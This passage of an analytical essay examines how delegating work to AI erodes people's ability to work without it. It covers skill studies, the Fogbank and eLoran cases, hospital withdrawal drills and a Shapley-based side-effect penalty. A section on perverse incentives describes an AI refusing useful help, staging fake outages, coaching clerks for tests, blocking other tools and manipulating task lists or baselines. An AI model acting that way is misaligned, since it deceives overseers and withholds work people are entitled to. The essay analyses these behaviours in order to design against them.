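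The studies disagree partly because their control groups did different things. Some compare an AI tutor with no help at all, which tests whether some teaching is better than none. Others compare ordinary classroom practice with a chatbot that solves the problems, which tests whether people can skip the practice and still learn. A firm considering delegating its payroll to AI is in the second situation, because its clerks would otherwise do the work. Tutoring studies therefore provide little evidence about how much skill that firm would lose, though they do show that AI use need not reduce skill.

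A study of call centres is harder to dismiss because it concerns people at work. Tsipursky describes research on 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15% more issues an hour after their company introduced an AI that suggested replies. During occasional outages, agents who had been using the AI kept some of the improvement. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the company's best ones. Outages are a good natural test of withdrawal because agents don't choose when they happen, but they provide weaker evidence than a randomised trial with a long follow-up.

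A plausible reason for the difference is that the agents had to read each suggestion, decide whether to use it and deal with the customer's reaction, so they kept practising most of the job. As Tsipursky says, nobody has tested that explanation directly. It is consistent with the puzzle study, where people who spent more time thinking for themselves before asking for help improved more, and the number of requests made no difference once the researchers allowed for thinking time. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* also found no harm after the assistant was removed, though over a very short period.

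Evidence about people's general mental abilities is even more reassuring but less relevant, because someone can keep a sharp mind into old age and still forget how to run a payroll. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. That may be because healthier people use more technology.

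The penalty counts only losses, so it is zero for any task where people improve. A designer should still include studies that found improvement when estimating the loss, because relying only on the experiments with unrestricted chatbots would make the penalty too high for an AI that works more like the call-centre assistant.

### The missing measurement of relearning

None of these studies measured how long people took to regain a lost skill. Liu and colleagues stopped after three problems, and the programmers and consultants answered their questions once. The Chinese study lasted 30 months, but it tracked students after they took up AI and did not measure how quickly they recovered after giving it up. The call-centre outages show what agents could do without the AI, but only until it came back.

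Experiments that timed relearning, such as the one by Arthur, Day and colleagues with a naval warfare simulation, tested people who had stopped doing the task altogether. People who delegate a task may still see the finished work every day, which could preserve part of the skill, or they may have got used to not thinking about it, which could make starting again harder. There is no evidence on which effect is stronger, and a designer who uses a relearning time from these studies is assuming that the two roughly cancel.

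This measurement would not be hard to add. Liu and colleagues could have given their participants thirty problems after removing the chatbot, paid for correct answers, and checked whether the gap closed by the end. If it did, much of what they observed would be a temporary drop in effort. To measure recovery in professionals, a hospital that drops its AI system, as some US health systems have done, could track its doctors' detection rates each month and compare them with those of a hospital that never had the system. Nineteen doctors would be too few for a precise answer, but even a rough recovery curve would show whether the loss lasts weeks or years.

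## Measuring lost institutional knowledge and infrastructure

A firm can lose the ability to run payroll without any of its clerks getting worse at it. Suppose six clerks know the whole process, and running it takes two, one to prepare the payments and one to approve them. Each clerk has a 15% chance of leaving each year, and the firm hires no replacements because an AI does the work. The chance that fewer than two of the six remain is 17% after five years and 66% after ten. If the remaining clerks kept in practice, withdrawal tests would show no loss of skill in either year.

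An article in Social Europe explains why firms and ministries let their human fallback capacity shrink. A British government trial with 20,000 civil servants found that an AI assistant saved each of them about 26 minutes a day. Such savings put pressure on managers to cut staff, and managers tend to cut junior posts first because junior work is the easiest for AI to match. But people learn to do senior work in junior posts. Output stays the same, so the usual performance figures give managers no reason to worry.

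Organisations lose equipment and software as well as knowledge. A hospital might sell its old scanner workstations, or a firm might let the licence for its previous payroll software lapse and then find that the supplier no longer sells it.

### What to record

Each kind of loss needs its own measure.

| What the organisation loses | What to measure |
|---|---|
| People who can do the work | How many have done the whole job without AI in the past year |
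| New recruits | Months to hire a replacement and train them to work unaided, and how many people could teach them |
| Know-how that nobody wrote down | Date of the last unaided run, and whether a competent newcomer can finish the job from the records alone |
| Equipment | Months to rebuild it and get it working |
| Contracts and licences | Months to renew them, if the supplier still offers them |

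Adding these numbers together would be a mistake, because some of the work can happen at the same time. If new staff can't train until the equipment works, the time to recover is roughly

$$T = \max(E, H) + L$$

where $E$ is the time to restore the equipment and licences, $H$ is the time to hire and $L$ is the time to learn the job. Suppose a firm needs two months for a payroll licence, three to hire clerks and two to train them. It will miss five months of wages, and with a monthly discount of 0.9 its unaided value $W$ for payroll is $0.9^5$, or 0.59. Keeping the licence active wouldn't help, because hiring takes longer anyway. Cutting the hiring time to one month would raise $W$ to 0.66.

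### How fast organisations forget

Economists who study organisational forgetting usually treat a firm's experience as a stock that grows with production and fades with time:

$$K_t = \theta K_{t-1} + q_t, \qquad c_t \propto K_{t-1}^{-b}$$

$K_t$ is the stock of experience in month $t$, $q_t$ is that month's output, and $\theta$ is the share of the stock that survives from one month to the next. The labour needed per unit, $c_t$, falls as experience grows, and $b$ sets how fast. If $\theta$ is 1, the firm loses no experience.

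Lanier Benkard's 2000 study of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner is the best-known evidence of lost experience in aircraft production. After Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, each aircraft took more labour to build than before, which is hard to explain if experience only accumulates. Benkard's estimates imply that roughly 4% of the stock of production experience disappeared each month.

When the model is applied to delegation, $q_t$ should count only the units that people produce without the AI. If a firm that has been producing steadily for a long time delegates everything for three years, and its stock of experience decays by 4% a month, it keeps 23% of that stock. If each doubling of experience cuts labour by 20%, a traditional rule of thumb for aircraft, the first unaided unit will take about 60% more labour than before delegation. After a year of unaided work, a unit will still take about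 23% more. Knowledge of payroll work may fade at a very different rate.

Darr, Argote and Epple looked for the same pattern in a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza stores (*The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, 1995). Unit costs fell as the stores gained experience, but the knowledge depreciated rapidly. It spread between stores with the same owner but not between those with different owners, so a firm may not be able to draw on its neighbours' experience in an emergency.

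How well a firm retains its production knowledge seems to depend heavily on who leaves. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a study of production costs for two airliners, the MD-80 and the L-1011, around labour strikes. Supervisors and managers replaced the striking workers on the line. At both companies, costs rose slightly just before and after the strike, then soon returned to normal. This is only weak evidence against long-term forgetting, because strikes are short and the workers come back. But it suggests that a firm can lose most of its practised workers for a while and recover quickly if a few people who understand production stay active. Delegating work to AI could leave a firm without such people if managers only ever see the finished work.

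All these studies infer knowledge from the cost of current production. That doesn't work when an AI does the work, because costs stay low however much the staff have forgotten. To measure what its staff still know, the firm has to have them do some of the work without the AI.

### Making Fogbank again

The United States stopped making a classified material called Fogbank in the early 1990s and later needed it to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, found that the responsible agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had lost most of what it needed to make more. The agency had kept few production records from the 1980s, almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left, and it had dismantled the factory except for a small pilot plant.

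The agency recognised the risk in 2000. It planned to build a new factory by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process, and to use the pilot plant in the meantime. The factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. In March 2007 the final batches of Fogbank turned out to have problems, an emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO points out that the factory's one-year delay matches the warhead's almost exactly. The formula for $T$ predicts this match when people can't learn until the equipment is ready.

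Of the $69 million often quoted as the price of relearning Fogbank, $22 million went to fixing the production problems, $23 million to developing a substitute material, and $24 million to keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby. The total excludes the cost of building the factory. Lost knowledge did not cause all of the delay. The agency also ran short of money for the pilot plant after 2003 and argued with its contractor over safety rules.

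In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said it had never lost the recipe and had faced the usual difficulties of starting complex production from scratch, though it conceded that retirements had made the job harder. It had been making the material successfully since spring 2008. In another commentary, the Center read the audit as evidence of bad management rather than missing expertise.

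The dispute matters less for measuring fallback capacity, because an organisation with the recipe but no factory or experienced staff still can't produce anything for years. It matters more for the penalty, which has to separate delays caused by an AI from delays caused by bad management. If an AI had been making Fogbank and had stopped in 2000, an estimate based on the eight years to successful production would include delays from a funding gap and a disagreement over safety rules, which a better-run agency might have avoided.

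### Closing the radio backup to GPS

Loran-C was a network of ground-based transmitters that ships and aircraft used for navigation before GPS. By 2006 the US government had spent $159 million upgrading it to a more accurate version, eLoran, which could take over if GPS failed. *Independent Assessment Team (IAT) Summary of Initial Findings on eLoran* (Parkinson, Doherty and colleagues, 2009) reports that 20 of the 24 transmitters had the upgrade. Finishing the system would cost $143 million, slightly less than the $146 million needed to dismantle it, and running it cost $37 million a year. The team unanimously recommended keeping it and warned of a "high cost to re-establish" it later.

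The government chose eLoran as the national backup for GPS in 2007, announced the choice in February 2008 and reversed it a year later. According to Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009), the Department of Homeland Security expected to save $190 million over five years, and its spokesman said that only a small segment of the population used the system. The Coast Guard began switching off the transmitters in February 2010.

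Congress then tried for years to restore a backup. *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, a US government history, records a 2014 law that restricted further dismantling and a 2018 law that ordered a land-based backup for GPS time signals within two years, if Congress provided the money. Phone networks and banks depend on those signals. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Timing Resilience and Security Act Roadmap to Implementation* (2021), published in January 2021 after the deadline had passed, sets out a plan and describes a $10 million trial of 11 technologies. RNT Foundation's *DOT must establish a terrestrial backup for GPS* (2026) says that no administration has ever asked Congress to fund the system. The foundation campaigns for such a backup, but its account fits the lack of progress.

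The United Kingdom, by contrast, lost its prototype eLoran service because it depended on transmitters in other countries. The service used a transmitter at Anthorn together with eight others in northwest Europe. Trinity House's *No. 27 of 2015* (2015), a notice to mariners, announced that the service would end on 31 December 2015, the day the French and Norwegian transmitters went off the air. The British transmitter still worked, but one transmitter can't give a position. In November 2025 the UK government set aside £71 million to begin a national eLoran programme, citing an estimate that losing satellite navigation for 24 hours could cost the economy £1.4 billion (*Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on*). Taggart (2026), in *Achieving National PNT Resilience*, says that Britain plans six transmitters. GPS World's *UK leading the West in PNT with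 clocks, eLoran and quantum research* (2025) gives January 2027 as the target for the first, so recovery will take at least eleven years from the shutdown.

These long gaps are weak evidence of how quickly engineers could rebuild a radio network, since for most of that time nobody was paying them to. A realistic estimate of recovery time has to include the time an organisation takes to decide to rebuild and find the money, which may be longer than the technical work. It's unclear how much the United States lost on the day it closed Loran-C, because few ships had the eLoran receiver needed to use the signal. The closure mostly destroyed the chance to have a good backup soon. Calculating $W$ over a few months would miss most of that loss, but measuring how long the country would need to build a working backup would include it.

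Nor was the saving foolish on its face. Sixteen more years at $37 million a year would have cost about $590 million, before repairs.

### Organisations that had to work without their computers

Cyberattacks are the closest thing to unannounced withdrawal tests of whole organisations. In March 2019 ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. Staff went back to pen and paper and switched some production lines to manual control, but many other lines stopped. At some plants, retired employees came in to show colleagues how to run things the old way. A test of the current staff alone would therefore have underestimated what Hydro could do. But the number of such retirees shrinks every year, and in ten years they may not be available. An AI-run plant might never have had workers who knew how to run it by hand.

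In May 2021 Ireland's public health service shut down its computers nationwide after a ransomware attack. Hospitals cancelled many appointments and kept records on paper. The attackers handed over the decryption key within a week, but restoring almost all the systems took about four months.

Both cases overstate what an organisation would lose if only its AI stopped, because staff also lost their email, records and ordinary software. But they may understate how helpless an organisation would be if it had delegated much of its work to AI. The Irish doctors could still diagnose patients because their computers only stored and moved information. An organisation that relied on AI for judgement could lose both that judgement and its records in an AI outage.

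AI services have failed too, but for much shorter periods. ChatGPT was unreliable for many users during much of 10 June 2025. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, cut many people off from both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. An organisation that relied on Claude as its backup for ChatGPT would have had no backup that day. Neither outage seems to have led to a published measurement of how well organisations worked without the AI. Most of the affected work could probably wait until the evening, so we could learn little about a month-long outage even from good data. The call-centre study described earlier is an exception, but it measured individual agents doing one kind of work.

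### A withdrawal drill for a hospital

Organisations can run a drill instead of waiting for an attack. There seems to be no standard drill for AI, so the figures here are suggestions.

The drill lasts 72 hours, from Thursday morning to Sunday morning, so it covers night shifts and part of a weekend. The hospital turns off every AI system that staff use, including those that read scans, draw up rotas and write notes, and it bans chatbots on personal phones. Ordinary software stays on. Staff know the month but not the date, and managers can't bring in extra people. Organisers add a few simulated problems, such as a nurse calling in sick at midnight or a scan filed under the wrong patient.

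Patients shouldn't bear the risk of the experiment, so a separate safety team keeps the AI running where the other staff can't see it, compares its output with their decisions, and steps in if a patient is about to be seriously harmed. The comparison also shows which mistakes the AI would have prevented.

The hospital passes only if it meets every criterion:

- Within 30 minutes, each ward has someone doing the work the AI did, with permission to override its last decisions.
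- Doctors read 95% of urgent scans within an hour.
- Routine work stays above 80% of its level before the hospital adopted AI.
- Every shift has a safe rota, and no plan depends on the same person being in two places.
- The safety team never has to step in.

A hospital that has no records from before AI could compare its routine work with that of similar hospitals that never adopted it.

Passing the drill is weaker evidence than it looks. With a monthly discount of 0.9, the first three days account for only about 1% of the weight in $W$. Staff can work overtime and postpone meetings and training for three days, but not for three months. Even if the safety team watches 300 patients and never steps in, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be about 1 in 100. A nearby hospital can take diverted ambulances during a drill, though perhaps not during a regional outage. The drill also leaves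 equipment and contracts in place, so it doesn't test how long the hospital would take to replace them.

A failed drill is more informative, particularly if the department keeps working without AI long enough to show the start of a recovery curve. Drills are also practice, so a hospital that runs them often should expect better results than one that has never held one, and it shouldn't use its own scores to estimate the loss at other hospitals.

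### What the penalty still needs

The recovery times give a sense of scale, but they can't simply go into the penalty.

| What stopped | Time to recover | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft workers on strike | Soon after the strike | Slightly higher production costs |
| Irish health service computers | About four months | Cancelled appointments and months of disruption |
| Fogbank production | About eight years from the start of the programme | $69 million in overruns, plus the factory |
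| British eLoran service | At least eleven years | £71 million to begin |
| US Loran-C network | Not replaced after sixteen years | $143 million would have finished the upgrade in 2009 |

People chose these cases because something notable happened, so averaging them would exaggerate the typical loss. Firms that went back to an old process within a week don't appear in audits. None of the cases involves AI. Each gives only a single recovery time, but measuring the penalty requires a month-by-month comparison with an organisation that never delegated the work.

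Social Europe proposes that institutions periodically test what their people can do without AI and track the gap between assisted and unassisted performance, which it calls a dependency index. It says almost no institution records one. The tests are a good idea, but the gap also depends on how much the AI helps, and it doesn't change if half the people who could teach the job leave. Institutions should record the unassisted score, the number of people it is based on, and the date they last did the work without AI.

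## Where the penalty miscounts or rewards the wrong behaviour

A withdrawal drill can show that an organisation has lost the ability to do a job, but not which AI is responsible. Suppose a firm has two AI assistants, A and B, and either can run the whole payroll. Before the firm had them, its clerks would have paid the wages every month, so $W$, the value people can obtain while the AI does nothing, was 1. With both assistants off, $W$ would now be 0.6. Either assistant would have caused this loss of 0.4 by itself, yet the penalty for each is zero.

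### Why both penalties come to zero

The zero comes from two problems described earlier, and correcting one leaves the other in place. The calculation for A assumes that only A stops, so B takes over the work. Its baseline assumes that A alone never acted, so B would have done the work from the start.

| Stops today | Never acted, in the baseline | Baseline value | Actual value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
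| A | A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A and B | A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A | A and B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A and B | A and B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Joint withdrawal therefore has to cover the past as well as the future. It should also cover any subagent, a second agent that an assistant has created to act for it. Naiff and Goel review a result that an agent can't escape a penalty for losing its own abilities by creating subagents. But a subagent that kept paying the wages would still hide the clerks' loss.

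*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that agents that each behave acceptably can still behave unacceptably as a group. It describes experiments on models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. Organisations of several such agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria.

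### Dividing the loss

Charging each assistant the full 0.4 would count the loss twice. A standard way to divide it is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Let $v(S)$ be the loss if only the assistants in group $S$ had ever done the work, measured with every assistant off. With $n$ assistants in all, the share of assistant $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

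where the sum runs over every group that leaves out $i$, including the empty one. The fractions are the weights you get by adding the assistants one at a time in random order. Here, whichever assistant comes first adds the whole 0.4 and the other adds nothing. Each is equally likely to come first, so each gets 0.2. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which traces the losses of AI financial agents to their causes, splits the credit evenly in the same way when either of two faults would have been enough.

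The shares need not be equal. If B handled only the tax calculations and would have caused a loss of 0.1 by itself, A's share would be 0.35 and B's 0.05.

The even split also gives the assistants a sensible incentive. If they share the reward for running payroll equally, each does better by taking part exactly when the total reward exceeds $\beta$ times 0.4. With penalties of zero, they would take the work however small the reward.

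The firm is the natural choice to calculate these shares, because it buys both assistants and can turn both off, while neither supplier can see what the other's product does. But the firm can measure only one of the losses it needs, the one caused by the group of assistants that actually did the work. It has to use a model of how skills fade to estimate the losses that other groups would have caused. In total, it needs three figures for two assistants and 1,023 for ten.

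For a whole profession, the job would fall to something like a regulator. Bank supervisors have a similar problem, since they worry about risk to the whole financial system but regulate one institution at a time. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, proposed dividing system-wide risk by Shapley value and tried the method on 20 large institutions. The method can also be used when models disagree, because averaging the shares from several models gives the same answer as dividing the average loss. A firm that thinks the true loss is equally likely to be 0.4 or zero can charge each assistant 0.1.

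*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that an agent's Shapley share can rise when it behaves better. Suppose A stops writing its own explanations for the clerks and links to B's, which are clearer. The clerks learn more and the loss falls to 0.35. But with A alone, the clerks would now have no explanations and the loss would be 0.5, so A's share rises from 0.2 to 0.225. The paper offers a method without this defect, but the shares it assigns add up to less than the total loss.

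A firm that can't model imaginary histories could divide the loss by use instead. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980)*, two women alleged that a drug their mothers took during pregnancy had given them cancer, but they couldn't identify which company had made it. The California Supreme Court held that each producer should pay according to its share of the market. If A had prepared three quarters of the payslips, the firm would assign a loss of 0.3 to A and 0.1 to B. This method needs only usage logs, but it assumes that every payslip contributes equally to the loss.

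For a penalty, it makes more sense to divide the whole loss among the AI systems than to assign a share to the manager who decided to delegate. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses Shapley values to divide an effect between an AI and a clinician in a sepsis treatment example. If the payroll manager is also included, as a third party without whom neither assistant would have done the work, the manager's share is 0.27 and each assistant's is 0.07. That may be a fair account of responsibility, but nobody subtracts a penalty from the manager's reward, so two thirds of the loss would be missing from every AI's objective.

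### How this compares with philosophers' accounts of harm

The zeros are an old problem in philosophy. On the most widely held account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. *Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) discusses a case in which two people independently shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. The account implies that neither shot harmed the victim.

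One response is that the shots harm the victim together. A simple version counts the smallest group of events without which the victim would have been better off, which leaves out irrelevant events such as a blackbird singing nearby. Joint withdrawal applies the same idea to AI systems. Carlson and colleagues reject this response, and two of their cases bear on how to divide the loss.

If two people each inject a victim with a harmless substance, the mixture can kill. Removing either injection would have saved the victim, so the pair isn't the smallest group whose removal prevents the death, and the simple version implies that the pair does no harm. The Shapley value avoids this. If assistant A prepares payments, assistant B approves them, and the clerks forget the job only because they have lost both tasks, each assistant's share is 0.2.

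In the other case, the second shooter fires at someone who is already dead, but would have killed him if the first shooter hadn't. Suppose A has run payroll for ten years and the firm installed B last month. If $v$ is defined as though B would have done the work for ten years in A's absence, B's share is 0.2, though it did almost nothing. If $v$ includes only the month B actually worked, and that month alone would have caused a loss of 0.02, B's share is 0.01 and A's is 0.39. The second answer seems clearly better.

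Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give a principled reason for preferring it. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. The heart attack killed him, even though he would have died anyway. They test for this by checking whether he would have lived without the heart attack if some other facts had stayed as they actually were, including the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him. By the same test, A caused the clerks' loss, because B did not in fact run payroll during those ten years. If A and B had shared the work throughout, each would have been part of a joint cause. The definition determines whether there was harm but not how much, so it complements the Shapley value.

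*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) comes closest to the penalty's form. It subtracts from an agent's utility a scaled term for the harm the agent does compared with a default action. Its main example shows another miscount. A disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. But half of the people killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of all patients, which the average survival rate doesn't show.

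The fallback penalty compares averages too, so an AI whose coaching makes half the clerks much better and the other half much worse might get no penalty. Taking the $\max$ separately for each clerk before averaging would fix this, but nobody can directly observe how each clerk would have turned out otherwise.

### Behaviour the penalty can encourage

Even a correctly calculated penalty gives an AI reasons to do things nobody wants. Estimates of how likely it is to do them in practice are mostly guesses, because no one has trained an AI on such a penalty.

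**Refusing useful help.** An assistant can avoid eroding skills by declining work. It would be most likely to refuse experienced clerks, who have the most skill to lose, and least likely to refuse people who would never have learned the job. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty with a similar effect. Language-model agents could grant favours, some of which were traps that harmed an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm in trap cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesting agents' success rate fell by the same amount.

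An automatic check that reported errors caused by earlier actions seemed to work better, because agents could keep granting favours but in safer ways. The equivalent here would be to show the assistant how clerks score without it on each task, so that it can change how it helps. Huang and Vishnoi consider putting the pressure on the user instead. In their model, people delegate more whenever their own expected loss, $(1-\theta)^2$ for someone of skill $\theta$, exceeds the AI's. If the AI's skill is 0.9, anyone below 0.9 gradually delegates more. If half of AI-generated outputs are detected, and detection raises the loss on each from 0.01 to 0.1, the threshold falls to about 0.77, so a clerk with a skill of 0.8 gradually returns to working alone. This approach suits an exam better than an office that bought the AI for people to use.

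**Overriding a decision to give up a skill.** The penalty may lead an assistant to keep calling clerks back to practise a job they have chosen to leave. Consent can justify a lower weight for a task if the people who agreed would bear the consequences. But then an AI can lower its penalty by persuading them to agree, for example by mentioning, truthfully, that hardly anyone does payroll by hand any more. People should therefore make the decision before the AI starts work, or through a process it has no part in, and they should be able to reverse it.

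**Blocking other tools.** With the starting-state baseline, an AI has a reason to interfere by stopping people from using any other tool that might erode their skills. Under joint withdrawal, this incentive depends on how the tools combine. If A and B are interchangeable, blocking B raises A's share from 0.2 to 0.4, so A gains nothing. If the clerks lose the skill only when both tools are in use, blocking B cuts A's share from 0.2 to zero. A designer can remove that gain by calculating $v$ from the tools people had chosen before A interfered. An even simpler solution is to give A no control over other software.

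**Staging outages.** In the simulation described earlier, people kept more skill when their AI failed regularly. An assistant with a fallback penalty could therefore gain by pretending to fail, particularly in a quiet week when a missed payroll run does little harm. Faked failures would also distort the outage record a designer might use to estimate the AI's real failure rate. Scheduled practice gives people the same benefit without the deception, so the assistant should be able to request it. Auditors can also check whether unexplained outages cluster when clerks' scores are low or the workload is light, since genuine faults should not depend on clerks' scores.

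**Coaching people for the test alone.** If the penalty depends on withdrawal tests, the easiest way for the AI to reduce it is to drill the clerks on the test questions just before they take them. Scores would rise on familiar payslips but not on an unfamiliar fault, such as a rejected payment file. Testers can look for that gap by mixing old questions with new ones. They can also hold each test on a random date and draw its questions from a large pool that the AI can't see. Coaching clerks for a test like that would be much the same as teaching them the job, which the firm wants anyway.

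**Influencing the task list or the baseline.** A firm may well ask its assistant to draft the list of tasks. If the list has 20 equally weighted tasks and the clerks forget one, the penalty is 0.05. The assistant can cut this to 0.01 by splitting the other 19 into 99 smaller tasks, and the longer list looks more thorough. It can influence the baseline just as easily, for instance by forecasting that the clerks would have resigned anyway.

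An example from Beckers and colleagues shows that a judgment of harm can depend on who lists the alternatives. A self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer considers only two options, doing nothing and hitting the fence, so it can argue that the car chose the less harmful one. Bob adds a third option, in which the car alerts him in time to steer, and concludes that the car harmed him and that the manufacturer's excuse fails. A payroll supplier could likewise compare its AI only with wages going unpaid, leaving out the option in which clerks prepare the payslips and the AI checks them. The people who depend on the work should decide which tasks and alternatives to count before the AI starts. Data from similar firms without the AI would be a better baseline than the AI's own forecast.

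Most of these repairs take information or control away from the AI, but an assistant that can't see the test questions, the clerks' history or the other software will also be worse at helping people stay in practice.

### Too weak to matter, or too strict to allow any work

Lindner and colleagues point out that a small scaling factor on the penalty may not prevent side effects, while a large one stops the agent doing its job, and the useful range between them can be tiny. Designers often start with a high value and lower it until the agent behaves well, but if they lower it in fixed steps, they can skip the useful range. The objection looks especially strong for human skills, because almost any help takes some practice away from somebody.

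Suppose the payroll AI has three options.

| Option | Task reward | Loss of fallback capacity |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does everything | 10 | 0.4 |
| The AI and the clerks share the work | 3 | 0.1 |
| The AI refuses | 0 | 0 |

The AI shares the work only if $\beta$ is between about 23 and 30. A designer who halves $\beta$ from 40 to 20 goes from an AI that refuses the work to one that takes it over completely. If sharing were worth 2 instead of 3, no value of $\beta$ would make the AI share.

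But if sharing were worth 8, it would be the best option for every $\beta$ between about 7 and 80. Developers can widen this range by building better ways to share work. So the best reply to the objection is that the penalty is all-or-nothing only when the AI's options are all-or-nothing too. In the test with favours, the penalty cut the harm rate by 45% but the number of favours by only 9%, which also counts against the objection.

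A designer can also cap the loss instead of penalising it. Lindner and colleagues note that a scaling factor can stand in for a constraint. In the example, requiring the loss to stay below 0.15 leads the AI to share the work whether sharing is worth 2, 3 or 8. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which studies networks of agents, derives the smallest penalty that keeps harm under a chosen bound. Halving the bound doubles the penalty. In its experiments, harm stayed within bounds and the trade-off between harm and overall welfare improved.

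Tuning $\beta$ is still difficult because the loss of fallback capacity can take years to show up. When a favour breaks someone's code, the effects appear within minutes, so researchers can try many settings in an afternoon. A firm that sets $\beta$ too low for payroll may not find out until the clerks fail a withdrawal test three years later, and by then it has only one data point. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* makes the related point that avoiding side effects is much harder in open social environments than in controlled ones. A limit on the loss has the same problem, because it only works if someone can measure the loss in time to act on it.

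### Whether the penalty has to judge which abilities matter

The penalty needs a list of tasks and weights, the kind of specification that side-effect penalties were meant to make unnecessary. The objection is that choosing the tasks and weights means judging which abilities people should keep.

The objection is correct, and it applies to side-effect penalties in general. Naiff and Goel give the example of an AI that measures its impact by how much mass it moves. Its actions might shift the Earth's orbit very slightly, and over a billion years that would count as a larger impact than killing everyone. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a penalty needs some notion of value, and that how to specify one is still an open problem.

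Leaving the penalty out is still a judgement, because it gives every human ability a weight of zero, which few people would defend explicitly. Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If the clerks would be at least as good at every task after sharing the work with an AI as after handing it over, sharing causes no more loss than handing it over under any weights. The weights matter only when each way of working preserves some skills better than the other does.

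Beckers and colleagues go further and treat room for disagreement as a strength. On their definition, an event harms someone only if it leaves them below a default level of wellbeing, and reasonable people can disagree about the default. Failing to tip a waiter counts as harm in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in countries where they don't. The definition doesn't settle such disputes, but it makes clear that they are about the default.

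The penalty could include a default in the same way. Let $D_g$ be the level of unaided capacity that people are entitled to expect on task $g$. The loss on that task becomes

$$\max\big(0,\; \min(W(s'_t,g),\, D_g) - W(s_t,g)\big)$$

If the baseline is 1, the actual value is 0.6 and people are entitled to expect 0.8, the loss is 0.2 instead of 0.4. This separates cases that the original formula treats alike. A trainee accountant who never learns to close the books because an AI does it has lost a skill that a traineeship is supposed to provide, so $D_g$ should be high. For a shop owner who would eventually have learned to fill in a tax return, and is glad not to, $D_g$ may be zero. No published penalty appears to use a default like this.

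The penalty doesn't determine what its default weights should be. Employers may want lower weights than their staff, and patients may want higher ones than either. An AI developer that ships one set of weights to every customer would be settling those disagreements for millions of people, most of whom would never see the numbers. It is also unclear how to weigh an old skill against a new one, such as spotting errors in the AI's work, because people who have lost the old skill or never learned the new one are badly placed to judge the value of the skill they lack.

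## Deciding how much fallback capacity to keep and how to keep it

Keeping people able to work without AI costs something every year, and most of the benefit comes only if the AI stops or people decide to stop it. The simplest way to price the loss is to multiply the yearly chance of withdrawal, $h$, by the loss if it happens, $L$:

$$\text{expected cost per year} = h \times L$$

In the three-year example, where a team delegates 80% of its work, $L$ reaches 1.19 years of output. If $h$ is 5% (an invented figure), the expected loss is about 0.06 of a year's output. The team is then producing about 0.09 more than it would have without AI, so delegation is still slightly ahead. The table repeats the calculation for other years.

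| Years of delegating 80% | Gain in yearly output | Loss if the AI stops | Expected cost at 5% | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.03 | +0.33 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.05 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 0.06 | +0.03 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.40 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The balance turns negative after about three years and three months. A team that delegated half its work would have a gain of 0.20 and an expected cost of 0.04 after three years, which is better on both counts.

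A team with a negative balance should delegate less rather than give up the AI. The balance compares the team with one that never delegated, and quitting would turn a 5% chance of losing 1.19 years of output into a certainty. In this example, the best share to delegate is 37.5% whatever the chance of withdrawal, because a unit of skill adds as much to output with the AI as without it. For a payroll AI that doesn't need the clerks' skill, the best share depends heavily on the chance of withdrawal.

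That chance is hard to estimate. A supplier that has gone three years without a long failure could still have a yearly chance of one as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. The loss also depends on how long the withdrawal lasts, and the 1.19 figure is for a permanent one. In a month without the AI, the team would lose only about 0.04 years of output, so month-long outages would have to happen three times every two years to match the expected loss from a 5% chance of permanent withdrawal.

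### Where the sum misleads

Expected loss is a suitable measure when a team can make up the output lost in a bad month, as with tax returns, but not for ambulance calls. Suppose an ambulance control room has the same skill as the team after three years, and a 5% chance each year of a month without AI, when staff could handle only about half the calls. The expected loss is only 0.2% of a year's output because it averages that month with all the normal ones. For services like this, it is better to set a limit on how bad the worst month may be.

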